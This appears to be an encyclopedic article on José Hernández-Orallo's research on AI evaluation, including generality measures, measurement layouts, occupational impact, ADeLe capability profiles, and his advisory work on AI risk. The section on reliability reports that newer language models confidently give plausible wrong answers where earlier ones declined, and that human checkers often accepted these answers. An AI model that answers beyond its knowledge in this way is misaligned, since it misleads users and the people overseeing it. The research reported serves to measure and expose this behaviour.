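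If the difficulties come from the tasks themselves, adding other agents to the comparison changes none of these values, whereas in item response theory it would. Under this measure, an agent can also be very general without being very capable, such as an assistant that can do simple things of every kind but nothing harder.

The authors applied the measure to people, animals and machines, using some old data. On the C-test, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series of that kind but missed easy series of other kinds. In the anYnt project's comparison, Q-learning was more general than people.

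A third data set came from ten rats that had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones. The rats' success hardly depended on the number of smells. This casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory capacity, although researchers usually score the task as if a rat remembers perfectly up to its limit and then fails.

The authors also tested Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general intelligence shows less strongly in abler groups. They looked for a negative correlation between capability and generality in 13 analyses, and found a sizeable one, −0.32, only among programs that classify iris flowers. When they measured the difficulty of classifying each flower differently, the correlation became +0.11. A reliable generality score therefore requires a good measure of difficulty. The strongest positive correlation, 0.92 for recognising objects in distorted images, may also result from the narrow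 range of difficulty in that experiment.

In 2021 the authors described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. Models in 2026 can do far harder tasks, but to be highly general in this sense they would also have to be reliable on easy ones. Hernández-Orallo later tested models' reliability on easy tasks in a paper in *Nature*.

### Inferring capabilities from test items

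A single scale of difficulty does not explain why an agent fails. Distant food is harder to see and to reach, so an agent that fails to get it may have poor vision or poor navigation. According to the Animal-AI project's history, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo obtained three years of funding in 2021 to work on this problem from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They named the project RECoG-AI, for Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence.

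The team's method, the measurement layout, is a statistical model of how a test item's features and an agent's capabilities combine to produce success or failure. For example, an agent probably has a problem with navigation if it fails to get large food far away, which is easy to see but hard to reach, but gets small food nearby, which is harder to see but easier to reach. The model uses many such items to estimate the agent's level on each capability and the uncertainty of each estimate.

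In a simple version, the chance of meeting each demand follows the formula of item response theory, with the capability as *θ*, the demand as *b* and *a* set at 1. The agent must meet all the demands to succeed, so the chances are multiplied. Suppose an agent has a capability of 5 for vision and 2 for navigation. On an item that demands 3 for vision and 4 for navigation, its chances are about 0.88 and 0.12, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If the food is closer and the navigation demand falls to 0, both chances are about 0.88 and it succeeds about 78% of the time. An evaluator can make such predictions for items that the agent has never attempted.

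Because the demands come from the items, an evaluator can fit a measurement layout to a single agent. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), John Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues used 69 simple tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics to profile 68 entrants without knowing anything about how these agents worked.

The method requires more knowledge than counting correct answers, because somebody has to decide which features matter and how they combine, and a wrong choice can produce a neat but meaningless profile. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, discusses a related objection, that evaluators who speak of a "navigation ability" treat an abstract idea as if it were a thing inside the machine. He replies that science uses many such constructs, including gravity, and that they are justified if people agree on what they mean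 and tests confirm their validity. For AI, he puts most weight on whether they predict future results.

Researchers have since used measurement layouts on groups of agents. *Beyond the high score* (2025) applies them to entrants in a cooperation contest. Some of the best-scoring agents did well mainly in situations that did not require cooperation. ADeLe, Hernández-Orallo's later method for language models, also compares the demands of each test item with a profile of capabilities.

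### The call for item-by-item results

All this work needs a record of which items a system got right, but most AI papers publish only averages. In "Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI", a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues asked researchers to break down results by item features and publish the result for every item.

Suppose a system that recognises pedestrians is right on 900 images out of 1,000, and all 100 failures are pictures taken at night. Nobody should use it after dark, but this is not clear from its overall accuracy of 90%. Other researchers can discover the problem from the item-by-item results, even if the developers did not think to check.

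Reporting practice has only partly changed. Some public evaluation projects, such as Stanford's HELM, release models' answers to individual questions, though HELM already did so before the article. In 2026 developers still generally announce a new model with one percentage for each benchmark, and outsiders can rarely see the answers behind it. One reason for caution is that published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Developers could avoid much of this risk by publishing each question's result and features without its text.

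### Fernando Martínez-Plumed and the study of occupations

Martínez-Plumed, who had worked with Hernández-Orallo on item response theory, earned his doctorate at UPV and is a researcher at VRAIN. Around 2020 he also worked at the JRC, funded by two Commission projects: AI Watch, which monitored AI development in Europe, and HUMAINT, which studies AI's effects on people. Through his work there, the Valencian work on evaluation reached economists who wanted to know which jobs AI would affect.

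The main result was "Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI" (2021), by the economist Songül Tolan, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo, Emilia Gómez of HUMAINT and two others. Few AI benchmarks resemble a job, which makes it difficult to match the two directly, so the authors connected them through 14 cognitive abilities, such as visual processing, planning and communication. They linked 59 generic work tasks, taken from surveys of workers and an occupational database, to these abilities, and then linked the abilities to 328 benchmarks.

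They estimated how active AI research was on each benchmark by counting mentions of it in an archive of AI publications and news. An occupation was more exposed to AI if it relied on abilities that attracted a lot of research. As a simplified example, suppose 20% of research concerns visual processing and 5% concerns planning. A job that is one quarter visual processing and three quarters planning scores 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75. A job with the reverse proportions scores 16.25.

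The authors found that AI might affect some jobs that earlier waves of automation had not affected. They also found that AI research was very active in processing images and sound and in controlling movement, although these abilities were linked to tasks that took up comparatively little labour in advanced economies. In "Does AI Qualify for the Job?" (2020), members of the same group had also run the mapping in the other direction, to find which areas of research would affect an occupation in a given way.

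The study's main limitation is that it counts documents about each benchmark, which measures research effort rather than what AI systems can do. If planning's share of research doubled to 10% without any success, the first job's score would rise from 8.75 to 12.5. A benchmark that systems have mastered may attract less attention, which would lower the scores of jobs that AI can already do. The study therefore shows where researchers were working in the years before language models became widely used, and its ranking of occupations is not a forecast.

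Later studies have used more direct evidence than counts of research papers, which measure neither what AI can do in a job nor what people use it for. *Follow the money* (2024) looks at the products that AI startups are building, and *Working with AI* (2025) looks at people's conversations with a Microsoft chatbot. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores 19,265 work tasks and estimates what share of each occupation AI could perform. The correlation between this share and observed use of AI is 0.60 across occupations but only 0.48 among cognitive ones, so what AI can do and what people use it for are evidently related but different.

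Later studies have made more use of the layer of abilities than of the count of documents. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) links occupations to 52 abilities and rates AI on each one partly from its benchmark results. This measures what systems can do more directly than counting documents does, but averaging benchmark results brings back the old problem of distinguishing performance from capability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which cites the JRC study, uses capability profiles instead.

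Hernández-Orallo also presented a taxonomy of abilities in a chapter on which AI capabilities to test and how, published in the OECD's 2021 volume *AI and the Future of Skills*. The OECD's own AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine scales.

### Technology readiness

In "Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels" (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo assessed how close AI technologies are to practical use. They adapted an engineering scale that runs from 1, where only the basic principles are known, to 9, where a system has been proven in real use. They rated each technology at several levels of generality. For example, a program that translates a fixed set of phrases can be fully ready, while one that translates any text in any language is still at an early stage.

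They found that narrow technologies, but not broad ones, had reached the highest levels of readiness. General-purpose language models have since become everyday products, so this finding describes AI in about 2020. The method still works for these models, because a model may be ready to summarise a report but not yet ready to act as a doctor without supervision.

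## Measuring language models and advising on AI risk

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Hernández-Orallo was among the outside researchers who looked for errors and dangerous behaviour in it, a practice known as red teaming. He notes on his web page that the *Financial Times* covered this work.

### Wrong answers instead of refusals

He was also studying whether newer language models had become more reliable. Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert, Hernández-Orallo and three colleagues published the results in *Nature* in September 2024 as "Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable". They compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an open scientific collaboration had built. The newer models were larger, or their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

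The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer geography and science questions, and rearrange information into a required form. For each kind of task, the team chose a feature that makes items harder for people, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They also asked people how difficult they expected items to be and used the answers to put all the tasks on one scale of human difficulty.

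The models failed more often on tasks that people find harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones, so users could not fully trust them at any level of difficulty. The newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*.

Early models had often avoided questions, but the newer ones did so much less and tended to give a plausible answer whether or not it was right. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reported that wrong answers made up a growing share of the responses that were not accurate.

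Suppose an early model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. A later one answers 70 correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 5. The later model is more accurate, but wrong answers make up five sixths of its failures, compared with a third for the early model, and users get far fewer warnings. This share can mislead on its own. A model that answers 90 correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 1 has an even higher share of wrong answers among its failures, yet it gives fewer wrong answers than either of the others.

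The team also asked people to check the models' answers. These people often accepted wrong answers, even on items they recognised as hard and even when they could say they were unsure. Hernández-Orallo later gave a talk in Cambridge on whether humans can supervise "ultracrepidarian" AI. The word describes someone who gives opinions on matters beyond their knowledge.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), several experts praised the study but pointed out its limits. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid objected that the models dated from 2023. OpenAI had just released o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and he found it did much better on the paper's examples of GPT-4's failures. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use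 language models for anagrams or sums. His colleague Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models still had the same faults. Because the team selected these examples, they don't show how common the faults were.

Later measurements showed large differences between models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed on ten slightly different versions of an instruction. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%.

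*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that larger models are more accurate than smaller ones at the start of an answer, but that one mistake leads to others faster. Some of the main figures come from models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The title of the *Nature* paper is therefore best read as describing models up to GPT-4. Stronger models since then are more reliable on such tasks, but there is still no level of difficulty below which they never fail.

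### How ADeLe works

The 2024 study needed a different measure of difficulty for each kind of task. Hernández-Orallo and Zhou then led a larger project to rate any written item on the same general scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. ADeLe uses a language model to work out the demands of each item, a task that experts had to do in measurement layouts, the earlier method from Cambridge.

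The method has 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and grew out of the list of abilities in the JRC's study of occupations. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Ten easy additions in one question, for example, give more chances of a slip than one addition, but no step is harder. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

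Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten could solve an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. The scales share this rule so that a 4 for logic is comparable to a 4 for natural sciences.

To rate an item, the team gave GPT-4o a description of each level of one scale, with three examples per level. They asked it to reason step by step and then choose a whole number from 0 to 5. The rater has to judge what an item requires, which is often easier than solving it. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales.

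One of these items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it 5 for applied sciences, which include medicine, and 4 for natural sciences. Its ratings were 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and unusualness, and 2 or lower for everything else. A model that reasons well but knows little medicine would probably fail this question, and an evaluator could see from the ratings that lack of knowledge was the likely reason.

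The team then estimates a model's ability on each scale. For natural sciences, it takes the items at level 1 that have no other demand above 1, then the items at level 2 that have no other demand above 2, and so on. The medical question therefore counts at level 5 for applied sciences but not for natural sciences, because its demand for applied sciences is higher. The team calculates the share of correct answers at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the area under this curve, which is usually the level at which it has an even chance of success.

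Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 for natural sciences and an accuracy of 62% on the roughly 3,800 items behind this estimate. Copying the level-5 items 500 times would have lowered its accuracy to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not have changed. Adding other models doesn't change a model's profile either, because ADeLe, unlike item response theory, uses only that model's own answers.

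*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses such profiles to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. A small model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands only 2 and 1 on these scales, while the hard olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5. Both scores fit a model that can reason up to a certain level.

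The team also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their developers say they measure. None covered a wide range of levels on the intended abilities while keeping other demands low. For example, a benchmark built from civil service examinations is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its items varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required.

### Predicting success on a new item

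The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each model, they trained a random forest, a standard program that combines many decision trees, on each item's ratings and whether the model had solved it. Given a new item's ratings, the program estimates the model's probability of success. For the medical question, it would rely on how the model had done on items with similar demands.

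They compared this predictor with two others that work from the text of the question: a small language model fine-tuned for the task and a random forest that uses an average of the question's words. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a predictor ranks successes above failures and is 0.5 for guessing. It is averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| New material | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Average of words |
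|---|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned language model, but using them takes much less computation. Once the ratings exist, the random forest takes about four seconds to train on a laptop, while the language model takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the ratings do clearly better, and their probabilities are also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points against 12 for the language model.

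Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks, and Fernando Martínez-Plumed puts it at around 90% in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. These figures probably come from the AUC for GPT-4o, which was 0.882 on familiar tasks, but an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right. GPT-4o's AUC also fell to 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the AUC was only 0.710 on new benchmarks.

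### Weak points

A language model does the rating, which is an obvious worry. Five of the authors rated a sample of 900 judgements by hand, with three people on each, and then discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Before the discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.83. When the team replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, agreement was 0.83 and the predictions were about as good. With a much smaller Llama model, agreement fell to 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse. The method therefore needs a capable model, but it does not have to be GPT-4o. A test with people who had not helped to write the scales would give stronger evidence that others understand the scales in the same way.

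The team also used GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, to help grade the answers and screen out unclear items. They dropped items on which the two graders disagreed about GPT-4o's own answers as well. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks. The ratings can't fully explain this, because it was also the easiest for the two predictors that don't use them, but the screening may have contributed. In all, the team removed about 27% of the original items. Real users also ask unclear questions, so predictions may be worse in practice.

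The 18 scales also may not measure 18 separate things. Eleven broader scales predict about as well, and so do the six most informative. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors concedes that the scales overlap but defends keeping them because they give more detailed explanations. The co-author also says the gain in AUC over the fine-tuned language model is small, but expects harder items to increase it.

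The first version of ADeLe has too few hard items. The best models in the study still solved many items at level 5, so some of their abilities lie above 5, where the curve is extrapolated. To fit the curve, the team assumed that success falls to zero at level 20. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so this version cannot measure their abilities precisely. The levels are also based on a rule of thumb about how many people could solve an item, which the team has not yet checked against a large human sample.

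Finally, a 50% chance of success is too low for most uses that require reliability. A user who needs 99% success has to look at the whole curve, which for a weak model may start well below 100% even at level 0.

### Public positions on AI risk

ADeLe measures what a model can do, but much of the debate on AI risk is about what models will tend to do and how people will use them. Hernández-Orallo's group plans to add scales for such tendencies, including deception, though his public statements on risk go beyond what he has measured.

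In 2023 he signed two public appeals. The March letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A one-sentence statement from May stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He still lists both signatures on his web page.

In his 2024 conference interview, he said that trusting AI too little is safer than trusting it too much. He has also said that existential risk comes less from losing control of AI than from human disagreement about the future. When he received the Aritmel prize in November 2026, he said that the opportunities of AI outweigh the risks if things are done well, and he called for international regulation.

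These positions are mostly compatible. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still consider a small chance of extinction worth a global effort. His November view also depends on things being done well, and a pause is one way to gain time for that. His view on trust is most closely connected to his research, since people in the 2024 study often accepted wrong answers. Too little trust also causes harm, for example when a doctor ignores a correct warning.

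The remark about human disagreement is harder to reconcile with the pause letter, which warned of losing control of civilisation. The May statement does not say how extinction might happen, so it is compatible with either concern. If disagreement is the main danger, international regulation is a natural response but hard to achieve, because states would first have to agree on what they want from AI.

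### Advisory work and training

Hernández-Orallo's main advisory role is on the EU AI Office's scientific panel, which he was appointed to in 2026. The panel's independent experts help the Office apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and can alert it to models that may pose risks across the Union. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The amount of computation is easy to check, but it is only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

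He also co-authored "The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations", a 2026 article in *Science* led by the AI Office. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, under which an authority should not impose a heavier burden than its aim requires. Applying it to AI means deciding how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Cheaper tests make that decision easier. ADeLe, for instance, has a light version with 6,179 items, which gave nearly the same profiles as the full set.

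The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Hernández-Orallo supports the code and submitted two sets of suggestions for improving it. He has also reviewed parts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and of a British government report on scenarios for AI in 2030. Through VRAIN, he joined the consortium of the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. In March 2021, the Spanish Senate's committee on economic affairs and digital transformation invited him to appear before it.

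Regulators and companies can use better tests only if enough people know how to design and interpret them. Hernández-Orallo co-founded the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which trains people to test the capabilities and safety of AI systems. He also helped found the *AI Evaluation Digest*, a newsletter on developments in the field.
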